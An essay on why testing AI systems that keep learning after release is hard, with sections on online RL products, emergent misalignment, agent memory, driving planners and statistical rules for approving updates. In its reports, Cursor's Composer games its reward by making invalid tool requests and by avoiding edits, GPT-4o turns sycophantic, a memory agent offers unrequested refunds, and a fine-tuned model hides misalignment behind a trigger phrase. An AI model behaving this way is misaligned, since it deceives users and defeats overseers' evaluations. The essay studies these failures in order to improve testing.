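Both theorems concern programs with unlimited memory. A computer with b bits of memory has at most 2^b states. If its rules are deterministic and it receives no new input, then within 2^b steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats the same cycle forever. Whether it stops is therefore decidable in principle, by running it for long enough. But with one kilobyte of memory, this might take 10²⁴⁶⁶ steps, which is far too many to carry out.

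The theorems also don't separate frozen systems from adapting ones, because they are about fixed programs. They do give reason to doubt that a full blueprint always makes testing unnecessary. If a learner's memory can grow without limit, no general method can work out from f and u whether the learner will ever reach a bad state.

In *Enabling V&V for Engineered Complex Systems via Resilient Design* (2016; "V&V" means verification and validation), Jackson Mayo of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States tries to extend the theorems to real machines. Mayo calls a system "effectively undecidable" if it has an exponentially large number of states and is otherwise generic. According to Mayo, tests or simulations of such a system do not establish any limits on its behaviour in any other scenario.

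"Effectively undecidable" is not a mathematical term, and Mayo's slides contain no proof that it applies to finite systems. The claim is still reasonable if we know only that a system is huge, because the system might be a combination lock. The argument therefore depends mostly on the word "generic". Engineers have verified circuits with 10⁵⁰ states, but those circuits were not generic, because they had a structure that the checking program could use.

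Mayo allows for such cases. If small changes to a system or its conditions cause only small changes in its behaviour, engineers can extrapolate from the situations they tested to similar ones. Mayo suggests that many biological and social systems evolved this stability, and says that today's complex digital systems mostly lack it. This is plausible, but it separates stable systems from brittle ones, while the sceptic was attacking the distinction between fixed programs and learners, either of which may be stable or brittle.

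### A fixed program that fails on day 248

The Boeing 787 airliner is a real example of the hidden counter. A software counter in its generator control units overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which sends the unit into a failsafe mode. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described the danger in a directive published in the Federal Register (2015). If the four main units had been switched on at the same time, all four would reach the limit together and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, whatever it was doing at the time. Having four units would not prevent this, because their histories would be identical.

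The directive does not give the counter's size, but a common type of 32-bit counter that ticks a hundred times a second runs out after 2³¹ ticks, or 248.55 days.

The generator controller did not learn from experience and its program was fixed, but its stored count changed, so it was not frozen in the strict sense. A tester who treated it as a simple frozen system could have run thousands of tests every day for eight months and seen them all pass. Boeing nevertheless found the fault in laboratory testing, before the directive. An engineer who knew about the counter could have set it near its limit and seen the failure within minutes.

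The FAA's first remedy was to have airlines switch off the power at least every 120 days. This left the faulty software in place but kept the counter from reaching even half its limit. Three years later, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required new software in all six of an aircraft's generator control units, after which the airline could stop the regular power-downs.

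### A learner that is easy to check

The alarm that moves its number w halfway towards each reading is an adapting system. Every new reading can give w a value it has never had before, so there is no useful limit on the alarm's states. Moore's theorem therefore doesn't help with it, but the alarm is still much easier to verify than the 787's controller.

Suppose every reading is 0 or 1. After ten readings, the earlier value of w contributes only 1/1024 of itself to the current value. The ten readings can come in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, and each pattern confines w to its own interval of width 1/1024. The alarm sounds when w is above 0.6, and only one of these intervals contains 0.6. So an engineer can work out 1,024 cases and know, for 1,023 of them, whether the alarm will sound, regardless of what the earlier readings were or how many there were. In the remaining case, the engineer has to look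 at earlier readings.

This works because the effect of past readings on the alarm fades at a known rate. Simple filters that smooth noisy measurements use the same rule, and control engineers have general proofs of stability for many systems of this type. But the engineer has to know the rule, because a tester who observes only the readings and whether the alarm sounds cannot rule out that the alarm also contains a counter.

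### Where more testing stops helping

The sceptic is right about any system with a known, manageable number of states and a reliable reset. The tester can cover every sequence that matters, so it makes no difference what happens to the system later. The sceptic is also right about systems like the alarm, where only the recent past has much effect. Their behaviour depends on experience they have not yet had, but that only means more work for the tester.

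A chatbot with a page of notes fits neither description, so its developers have to sample, as they would with a large frozen system. In principle, the 3/n rule applies to histories as well as to queries. Suppose developers simulate 3,000 users, each of whom has ten conversations a day for a year, and find no failure. They can then claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of such histories contain a failure. This takes about 11 million conversations, while a frozen chatbot would need 3,000 to support the same claim about single conversations. The difference is still only one of degree, provided the simulated histories come from the same mix as the real ones.

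Nobody has a sample of the histories that an adapting system will learn from next year. Frozen systems also meet unfamiliar inputs, but those inputs don't change how they respond to others. If people begin asking a frozen chatbot about a new tax, the tester needs to check only the new questions. If an adapting chatbot learns from those conversations, its answers about old taxes may change too, so an unforeseen event can invalidate test results for questions users were already asking.

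Recordings of real use do not solve this, because the system helped to produce them. Suppose developers replay old conversations to a chatbot that has since changed, and in 1% of turns it gives an answer that would have led the user to say something else. Only 37% of 100-turn conversations would remain realistic to the end, and fewer than 1% of 500-turn conversations. Simulated users can respond to the new answers, but the test is then only as good as the simulation. Adding more real users does not produce longer histories. A million people can supply a million conversations in a day, but observing what a year of ordinary use does to a copy still takes a year, and the oldest copies in use always have longer histories than anyone has seen before.

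The difference is therefore one of kind when the tester has no usable limit on what the system can carry forward, and can neither predict nor realistically sample the histories it will go through. More tests of the same sort would not remove this difference. The same can be true of a machine with only a few states if the tester has no reset or spare copies, because after each test the tester can no longer run another from the same starting point.

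Developers can address most of these conditions. If a chatbot has ten conversations a day and developers erase its notes every week, no copy carries forward notes from more than 70 conversations. After one week with 3,000 independent users and no failures, the 0.1% bound would apply to complete histories instead of fragments. The bound would still require that later users resemble the first ones and that the chatbot has no lasting effect on them. Each erasure would also remove everything the chatbot had recorded about its user.

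## What has happened when AI systems changed after they were tested?

Most deployed AI models still keep their weights fixed while people use them, but products that learn from use are no longer rare. The evidence about these products comes from a few companies' accounts of their own systems and from a larger number of laboratory experiments. The companies describe real use but choose what to publish. Experiments are easier to check, though most only imitate real use.

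### Which systems now learn from use?

Many chatbots and coding agents already learn by storing memories, but learning by changing weights is rarer. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe the usual practice in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding actions that turn out well. Developers train the system, freeze it, and retrain it only when it starts to do badly. AlphaGo had stopped learning before it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the programs that steered high-altitude balloons had also stopped learning before they were used. Behdin and colleagues want developers to let systems keep learning after release wherever the systems can still measure their own success. Examples of companies doing this would help their case, but they discuss only two, Lyft and Cursor.

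Lyft's system, introduced in 2021, assigns drivers to passengers and updates its estimates from the outcomes. Each assignment changes where a driver ends up, which affects the assignments that are possible next. According to Behdin and colleagues, the system let drivers complete millions more rides a year and brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue. Lyft's team said that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Before the full launch, the team ran switchback experiments, in which a market alternates between the old system and the new one.

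Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company retrains Tab on the suggestions that users accept and reject. Releasing a new set of weights and collecting the data for the next one took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, so if they arrived at an even rate, each version would handle 25 to 33 million requests before it was replaced.

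They illustrate the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same number of requests. Nearly all of the improvement came from Tab showing fewer bad suggestions.

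By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release new weights as often as every five hours. Before each release, it ran the new version through a set of tests and held it back if the results were significantly worse. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

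Tab and Composer are versioned systems, so Cursor can test every set of weights before release, but hardly anyone else could finish an evaluation within five hours, let alone two.

### When users' approval is the training signal

Microsoft's Tay, released on Twitter in March 2016, is the best-known early failure of a chatbot in public use. Microsoft withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. The company said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. Some of the messages only repeated what users had told Tay to say, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from learning.

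A better-documented case is GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release, and explained what went wrong in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

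The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, so OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and said that it would let such concerns block a future release, even without measurements to support them.

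This was an ordinary release of a frozen version, so better tests could have caught the problem. The user trial is more worrying because it measured approval, which the update had learned to win. Running the same trial with ten times as many users would probably have led to the same mistake with even more confidence.

Composer also learned ways to earn reward without doing the work. It uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid tool request. Composer then began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid requests as failures.

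Composer's other trick, which was harder to spot, was to ask the user a question instead of editing. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so asking carried no risk. Tab's simplified reward contains the same incentive, because showing nothing earns 0 and showing a suggestion that is likely to be rejected earns less. This is intended for Tab, since a distracting suggestion is worse than none. In Composer, it rewarded putting off difficult edits, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Jackson and colleagues caught this through monitoring and changed the reward.

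Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make such tricks harder to get away with than simulated tasks do. A model that cheats on a benchmark gets a higher score, while a programmer whose code doesn't work will complain. This is plausible for code, which either runs or does not, but less convincing for conversation, where GPT-4o's users rewarded the fault. The argument is conditional on a reward that captures what users want, and OpenAI's reward did not capture this.

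### Narrow training with broad effects

OpenAI's change to GPT-4o's general behaviour caused a general fault. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) showed that a much narrower change can also have broad effects. They gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the problem. Then they asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, for example, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

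The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a computer security class. That model did not become misaligned, so the insecure code alone was not enough. One explanation is that the original examples taught the model to act like someone who harms the people they work for.

In another version of the experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger phrase. After training, the model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and behaved normally otherwise, so an evaluator who didn't know the phrase would probably have passed it.

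Later experiments reproduced the effect without training on code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in models with half a billion parameters. However, OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore its behaviour.

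These researchers deliberately chose harmful data and trained on it in one step, whereas a system in ordinary use would meet such data mixed with a great deal that is harmless. Betley and colleagues also chose their eight questions because they were revealing, and the rate was much lower on a wider set. We therefore can't tell from the experiments how often learning from use would produce such a model. But they are evidence against retesting only the skill that an update was meant to change, since testing the coding model's code would have revealed nothing about its advice on other subjects.

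### Agents that change their own memory

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao et al., 2025) studies agents that modify themselves through their weights, memory, tools or working procedures. In one experiment, a coding agent built up a memory of its experience with ordinary programming tasks while its weights stayed the same. It refused nearly all of a set of requests for malicious code before building up this memory, but only a little over half afterwards. The paper also describes a customer-service agent whose memory linked refunds with high satisfaction ratings. Like Composer, this agent found an easy way to score well, and began offering refunds to customers who had not asked for them.

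Routine memory maintenance can also remove safety rules. When an agent's record of past events gets too long, many systems replace it with a summary. *Learning on the Job* cites a finding from *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) that summarising lost 60% of the stored facts and silently dropped restrictions on the agent's behaviour. Even an entry that remains in the store may rank too low in searches for the agent ever to retrieve it as newer entries accumulate, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls "functional forgetting". A tester who finds a safety rule in the store might therefore wrongly conclude that the agent still follows it.

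*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested how much today's agents improve over sequences of related tasks in six fields, including software engineering, poker and forecasting disease outbreaks. Each sequence had a hidden regularity for the agent to discover. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure names and inconsistent price formats, and it scores higher the fewer queries it needs. Halfway through, the benchmark renames tables and changes the format of some columns, so part of what the agent has learned is now wrong.

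The researchers ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start for every task. They then calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 with fresh starts and 55 with experience, it has gained 15 of the 60 points it could have gained, or 25%. Testers can also use the comparison to see how misleading a test of fresh copies would be about a system that has been in use for a while.

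The best system gained 25.4% simply by keeping the whole earlier conversation in the context of its model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. All twelve systems gained on average, though the lowest gain was only 6.2%. Asawa and colleagues conclude that this simple method outperforms dedicated memory systems, which is true of their overall ranking but not of every comparison. With GPT-5.4, a memory system called Mem0 gained 20.2%, compared with 20.1% for keeping the whole conversation. A more elaborate system called ACE gained only 8.6% and cost more to run than any other.

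In the database task, some systems also made early mistakes about how the data were organised and had difficulty correcting them, even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. None of the systems learned much on studies of disease in different groups of people, apparently because they mistook coincidences for real patterns. The sequences contained at most a few dozen tasks in most fields and 90 in one, so they cannot show how a year of use would change the systems. None of the systems changed its weights, and the benchmark measured performance but not safety.

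*Learning on the Job* reports more favourable results. Its agents started with an empty memory and attempted 97 customer-service tasks for a bank four times each. With a correction after each failure, Mistral Large went from solving 9 tasks on the first attempt to 23 on the fourth, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. A test of the first attempt alone would therefore have badly underestimated how well both systems later performed.

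| Model and feedback | Average success rate over four attempts |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% |
| Mistral Large, told only whether it succeeded | 10.3% |
| Mistral Large, given corrections | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, given corrections | 39.7% |

Mistral Large mostly kept its old skills when it was given memory. Without memory, it solved 13 tasks at least once. With memory, it still solved 11 of those 13 when it learned only from whether it had succeeded or failed, and 10 when it learned from corrections. Losses of that size could easily be due to chance. New skills were less reliable. After solving a task with the help of corrections, Mistral Large failed it on the next attempt 35% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 17% of the time.

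The setup was unusually favorable to the agents because the feedback was always correct, unlike users' feedback, and the same tasks came up repeatedly. The researchers ran each condition only once, and they work for the company that makes the memory system. The results are still good evidence that an agent can learn from experience without losing much of what it could do before, at least over a short period and with correct feedback.

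### Driving models: which passed tests later failed?

A system's average score can stay the same while it fails cases it used to pass and passes others it used to fail. For a car, the new failures matter a great deal. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) counted them for two planners, which are neural networks that choose a car's path. They retrained each planner on seven groups of recorded driving scenes, one group after another, and tested it in 20-second simulations. To pass, the car had to make reasonable progress without causing a collision, leaving the drivable area or going the wrong way.

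They compared several ways of updating. One changes all the weights. Another freezes the original network and trains only small added modules called adapters. A third also trains adapters but uses *replay*, which mixes some stored examples from earlier groups into the training data. The table gives the results of the main run on 56 test scenes.

| Planner and method | Passed before the updates | Of these, failed afterwards | Failed before, passed afterwards |
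|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, all weights | 32 | 19 | 4 |
| PlanTF, adapters | 32 | 12 | 4 |
| PlanTF, adapters and replay | 32 | 9 | 5 |
| Diffusion Planner, all weights | 48 | 14 | 3 |
| Diffusion Planner, adapters | 48 | 28 | 2 |
| Diffusion Planner, adapters and replay | 48 | 1 | 2 |

After all its weights were updated, PlanTF failed more than half of the scenes it had previously passed. Freezing the original network and training adapters did not reliably protect old skills, since Diffusion Planner lost twice as many passes this way as it did when all its weights changed. Replay prevented almost all of those losses, and so did restricting updates to directions that earlier data made little use of. PlanTF still lost 9 of its 32 passes with each method.

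Some of these changes are training noise. When Li and colleagues repeated a PlanTF run with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the training examples, the two planners disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenes. Some of the 9 scenes that PlanTF lost with replay may therefore be noise rather than forgetting, but a loss of 28 scenes is well outside that range.

The order of the groups mattered much more than the seed. Diffusion Planner began with a driving score of 0.823. After the adapter updates, it scored 0.318 with one seed and 0.364 with another in the original order, but 0.776 when the order was reversed. A group labelled "stationary", which came last in the original order, caused most of the drop. When Li and colleagues moved it to fourth place, the planner's score collapsed again after that update, and the next update reversed most of the loss. Testing only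 the finished planner would not have revealed this collapse, but it would have affected anyone who used the planner between those two updates.

The results also show how easily a worse planner can pass a release test. A simpler test compares the planned path with the one the human driver took, without simulating the consequences of the planner's own moves. Six of 12 updated versions of PlanTF scored better than the original on that test, but all 12 scored worse in the simulations.

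None of Li and colleagues' 24 main runs measurably improved on the original planner in simulated driving. The 56 scenes were too few to reveal a small improvement, but all eight finished planners tested on a larger set of 630 scenes scored below the originals. This is stronger evidence about their training recipe than about retraining in general. Li and colleagues used a fixed schedule, did not pick the best version along the way, and left out a form of weight averaging used in the published Diffusion Planner. That omission may have contributed to the planner's collapse. They also simulated the updates with old recordings rather than having cars learn on the road.

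*What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, by an overlapping team, separates the effect of order from noise more thoroughly. The researchers trained a model to predict where vehicles would go on four kinds of road: urban merges, highway merges, intersections and roundabouts. They tried all 24 possible orders with four learning methods, three times each, for a total of 288 runs. They measured the error on each kind of road just after the model had learned it, and how much the errors on earlier roads changed later. Order accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation in these measures.

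Between 90% and 99% of the effect of order came from which road type the model learned first, so the effect is weaker evidence than it appears that the whole history matters. The urban merges had only 5,378 examples, and every other type had at least nine times as many. Models that started with urban merges missed the vehicle's true position by 21.5 metres on average, while models that started with another type missed by 1 to 3 metres. Once the researchers left out the six orders that began with urban merges, order accounted for 19% to 31% of the variation on three of the four measures, and training noise accounted for 46% to 51%. On the fourth measure, order still accounted for more of the variation than noise did.

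In both driving studies, most of the effect of order came from one difficult group of data. The bad start also did little lasting harm to the predictions for urban merges. By the end of training, their average error was between 0.96 and 1.18 metres, whether the model trained on them first, last or in between.

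## How much does a test of one version say about the next?

The most common way to keep a changing system testable is to release it in versions. If every version got a full set of new tests, we would know as much about each one as we do about a system that never changes. Few developers have the resources for that, so they also rely on what they learned from earlier versions.

### What an old record proves

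Suppose a system completes 3,000 runs without a failure, which by the 3/n rule puts its failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the developer then updates the system, those runs alone prove nothing about the new version, because an update may change one answer in a million or all of them. In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) note that the recommended statistical methods treat any change to a system, or to the way people use it, as invalidating the earlier evidence, so testing has to start again.

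Discarding the old test runs seems wasteful if the update fixes one small bug. But to count them, an assessor needs an assumption about how updates affect failure rates. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much an assessor can conclude from the most natural assumption, that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

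Let p be the old version's failure rate and c the assessor's confidence that the update did no harm. (Here "confidence" means the assessor's own probability, unlike the 95% in the 3/n rule.) With probability c, the new rate is at most p. With probability 1 − c, the update did harm, and nothing limits how much, so in the worst case the new version fails every time. The chance that it fails on its first run could therefore be as high as

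c × p + (1 − c) × 1

If p is 0.001 and c is 90%, this comes to about 0.10, a hundred times the old rate. Nearly all of it comes from doubt about the update, so more testing of the old version would barely reduce it. Even if the old version never failed, it would still be 0.10.

A few tests of the new version help a lot, because a system that fails every time can't pass any of them. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old version's failure rate was below 0.1% and 90% sure that the update did no harm. According to Littlewood and colleagues' tables, ten clean runs of the new version lower the worst-case chance of failure from about 11% to 0.5%, and 1,000 clean runs lower it to just over 0.1%. Further runs make almost no difference, because the assessor's assumptions give no weight to rates below 0.1%. To do better, the assessor needs some reason to think the old version might never fail.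 If there is an even chance of that, 10,000 clean runs lower the worst case to about 0.004%. That may be a fair assumption about a simple program that shuts down a reactor, but it is hardly a fair one about a language model.

Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and their colleagues developed this approach, called *conservative Bayesian inference*, over many years. In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, the assessor starts by giving a probability to every possible failure rate, which is a more detailed opinion than most people can justify. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs and calculates the worst conclusion consistent with them.

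Littlewood and colleagues show that starting with the same opinion of the new version as of the old can be far too optimistic, even if the new version is certain to be no worse. Suppose the old version was thought equally likely to be perfect or to fail one run in ten. If the same is assumed of the new version, a hundred clean runs would practically rule out the second possibility and leave an expected failure rate of about 0.0003%. But the update may have improved a bad version only enough for it to fail one run in a hundred. Such a version would get through a hundred runs 37% of the time, so the expected failure rate would be about 0.27%, roughly a thousand times higher.

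### Miles driven by older software

The question matters especially to makers of self-driving cars, who keep updating the software while test miles accumulate. By the 3/n rule, a car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers, and no company wants to restart that count after every release.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider an assessor who is 90% sure, before any road tests, that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, the remaining 10% is the probability that the car is no safer than human drivers. The odds that the car is safer are then 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. A car that is a hundred times safer would almost certainly drive 69 million miles without a death, while a car at the human rate would do so about 47% of the time.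 Driving that far without a death therefore roughly doubles the odds, to the required 19 to 1. An assessor who starts only 10% sure needs 476 million miles, considerably more than the 3/n rule requires.

Suppose the car has driven the 69 million miles and the company then updates its software. To claim that the new software is as safe as human drivers, with the same 95% confidence, the assessor needs further miles without a death:

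| Confidence that the update did no harm | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The last figure is far higher than the 69 million miles the original software needed because the assessor started with a much weaker assumption about the new software. The assessor had good reasons to trust the original software before it went on the road, but assumed only that the new software is probably no worse than the old. An assessor with equally good reasons to trust the new software could ignore the old miles and ask for 69 million new ones.

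Another odd result is that, beyond a certain point, more clean miles by the old software reduce the assessor's confidence in the new software. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues explain that the assessor has said how likely the update is to have done harm, but not in which circumstances. In the worst case, it did harm exactly when the old software was superb. Each clean mile is then evidence that the old software was superb, and therefore also that the update made it worse.

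They avoid this with a stronger assumption, *unconditional improvement*, under which the chance that the update did harm doesn't depend on how good the old version was. Engineers can sometimes justify this assumption, for example by adding an independent monitor that can only stop the car safely. Barring design errors, the new car then fails only in situations where the old one would have failed too. Under this assumption, more clean miles by the old software never reduce confidence in the new. But until the new software has driven, no number of those miles can guarantee more confidence in it than the assessor has that the update did no harm.

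Retraining a neural network, unlike adding a monitor, can change the network's response to any situation. Li and colleagues' retrained driving planners show that an assessor can't simply assume that retraining does no harm. A good record of past updates would be better support for that assumption. By the 3/n rule, though, the company would need 300 harmless updates to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% do harm, and it would have to test each one well enough to know that it was harmless.

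If we add up the miles driven by many releases as if they were one car, we assume that the rate of fatal accidents never changed. Suppose ten releases each drive 27.5 million miles without a death. Together they reach 275 million miles, which shows that their *average* death rate is no higher than human drivers'. But the latest release has driven only a tenth of those miles, so its rate could be ten times the human rate without making the record implausible. The total counts fully as evidence about the latest release only if no update made the car less safe.

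Zhao and colleagues suggest one defence of the constant rate. A simple safety system without machine learning may catch most dangerous failures, and may stay the same while the rest of the software changes. They call this a first approximation, because retraining changes which failures the safety system has to catch. They also mention an earlier study in which accident rates seemed constant over time, but don't think it is enough to justify the assumption.

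If the old version's record includes failures but doesn't identify their type, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends calculating the confidence for every possible mix of types and using the lowest.

### When the average improves and old cases fail

After an update, developers normally repeat their old tests to see whether anything has stopped working, a practice called *regression testing*. For a learned model, comparing only the overall scores can miss new failures, because new passes can offset them. Li and colleagues therefore counted the two separately for their driving planners.

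*One Verdict Is Not Enough* (Huo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of V-JEPA 2, Meta's video model, on 506 pairs of videos. In each pair, one video shows something physically possible, such as a barrier stopping a solid object, and the other shows something impossible, such as the object passing through. The model had to pick the possible one under each of four settings, which varied how much of the video it used at a time. The researchers then changed how their test program scored the model, without changing the model's weights. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.1%, even though the model was right under fewer settings on 114 pairs and under more settings on only 100.

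Even the higher accuracy was misleading. It covered only the pairs on which the model was right under more than half of the settings or wrong under more than half. The number of these pairs fell from 470 to 442, while the number the model got right fell from 228 to 226, so accuracy rose only because fewer pairs were counted. The change would have passed a release rule that required only that accuracy not fall. The case also shows that "version" should cover the whole chain from input to verdict, including the code that prepares the inputs and scores the outputs, because someone who tracked only the weights would have thought that nothing had changed.

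The remedy is to list the individual tests that got worse and have someone look at them. Huo and colleagues treat each worse result as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a fault. Developers can also choose critical tests that every version must pass, whatever its average score.

V-JEPA 2's results were reproducible, so every change on the list was real. When a system's answers vary randomly between runs, many apparent changes are due to chance. If developers run 1,000 tests twice on an unchanged system that passes each test 90% of the time, about 90 tests will pass the first time and fail the second. To distinguish these from real losses, developers need to repeat each test and compare pass rates between versions.

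### Testing every version on the same questions

A test set gradually loses its value if developers use it to choose between updates, even if they never train on its questions. Suppose they test 100 candidate updates on the same 1,000 questions, and each candidate's true accuracy is 80%. The scores will vary by chance, typically by about 1.3 points, and the best will probably be around 83%. If the developers release that candidate, they will report a three-point improvement that users never see. If they then build new candidates from the winner and choose again, the error grows.

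Testing each version on new questions prevents developers from fitting it to a test they have already used. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) tests each candidate only on data that arrive after the candidate is ready. The paper also mentions methods from machine-learning competitions, where many teams submit models to the same hidden test. One of these, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, so competitors learn little from each attempt.

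However, new questions make a change in the score harder to explain, because the new test may be easier or harder than the old one. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), proposes three measurements to deal with this. The paper considers medical software that its maker updates in separate steps along with the test data.

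*Learning* is the new model's score on the new data minus the old model's score on the same data. *Potential* is the old model's score on the old data minus its score on the new data, so it shows how much harder the new data are for a model that nobody has updated. The two fit together simply:

change in reported score = learning − potential

For example, suppose the reported score rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If the old model also scores 0.8 on the new data, learning is 0 and potential is −0.2, so the test became easier and the model is no better. If the old model scores 0.6 on the new data, learning is 0.2, so the model improved.

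*Retention* is the new model's average score on all the earlier test sets, with more weight on recent ones. In the experiments, each set counts about 61% as much as the next newer one. With three earlier sets, the weights are about 51%, 31% and 19%, so a drop of 30 points on the oldest set lowers retention by less than six points. If the patients represented by that set still use the device, the maker should also check the score for each set.

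Burgon and colleagues tried the measurements on a model that classified X-ray images while the mix of hospitals and machines changed. When they froze all but the model's last layer, its overall score fell over four updates. Retention stayed fairly steady but learning never reached potential, so the model was failing to adapt to new patients rather than forgetting old ones. In another experiment, the highest score came at the step with the lowest potential, which suggests that the score was high more because the test was easy than because the model had improved. The measurements help diagnose an update, but a developer still has to decide how much loss is acceptable.

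### Small losses that add up

Approval rules often allow a small loss, since no test can show that two versions are exactly equal. If each update may be up to two percentage points less accurate than the version before it, ten approved updates can take a system from 90% to 70% accuracy without breaking the rule. Researchers first noticed this in drug trials that compared each new drug with the previous one, and called it *bio-creep*.

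Feng and colleagues simulated repeated updates to software that detects a disease. They tracked its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than five points. In one simulation, each new proposal lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which measure fell. Each proposal looks reasonable on its own, but two in a row lower both measures by 1.25 points.

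In another simulation, the proposals improved for fifteen steps and then alternated between getting worse and better. The table gives the final specificity under four approval policies. Sensitivity was nearly the same.

| Policy | Proposals keep getting worse | Proposals improve, then rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.7% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.9% | 80.1% |
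| Compare with the original | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 78.1% | 79.9% |

Comparing each proposed update with the last approved version produced bio-creep in the first simulation. Comparing it with the original version prevented this, but did badly in the second simulation. Once the software had improved by ten points, an update could lose nearly all of that gain and still pass. Comparing each update with every approved version worked well in both simulations.

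However, the strict policy slows down good updates. When every proposal was four points better than the current version, specificity averaged 75.3% over the simulation under this policy, compared with 79.0% when the software accepted every update immediately.

According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's medical device regulator compares a retrained model with the last version it registered and requires a new review if performance differs by a statistically significant amount. Keeping that reference fixed guards against small changes adding up between registrations. But with only 100 test cases, a fall from 90 correct answers to 84 could easily be statistically insignificant, so the rule works only if the test is large.

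The choice of reference version also affects research results. A standard measure of forgetting compares a model's final score on each task with its score just after it learned that task. Li and colleagues found no detectable change by this measure in the driving planner PlanTF, although the retrained planners drove worse than the one they were meant to replace. On average, the driving had already worsened by the time the planner finished learning each group of scenes, so the measure started from a score that was too low.

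### One mistake in a hundred

Approval tests also make mistakes. If a test has a 1% chance of accepting a bad update, and 100 bad updates come up for approval independently, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The risk is lower if most of the proposed updates are good, but it keeps growing for as long as bad ones arrive.

This matters for AI agents that improve themselves, because they can propose updates much faster than people can. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes a statistical test for deciding which updates to accept. The old and new versions attempt the same tasks, and the method calculates a lower limit on the true improvement. If an agent accepts an update only when this limit is above zero, it keeps the old version whenever the evidence is unclear.

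One of the paper's formulas uses only the tasks on which the versions disagree. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 1,000 tasks, with the new version succeeding on 65 and the old one on 35. The measured improvement is three percentage points. The formula gives a lower limit of about half a point, with at most a 2.5% chance that this limit is too high, so the update passes. If the split had been 55 to 45, the lower limit would not have been positive. The calculation assumes that the tasks are a random sample, which is no longer true if the agent designed the update to do well on those tasks.

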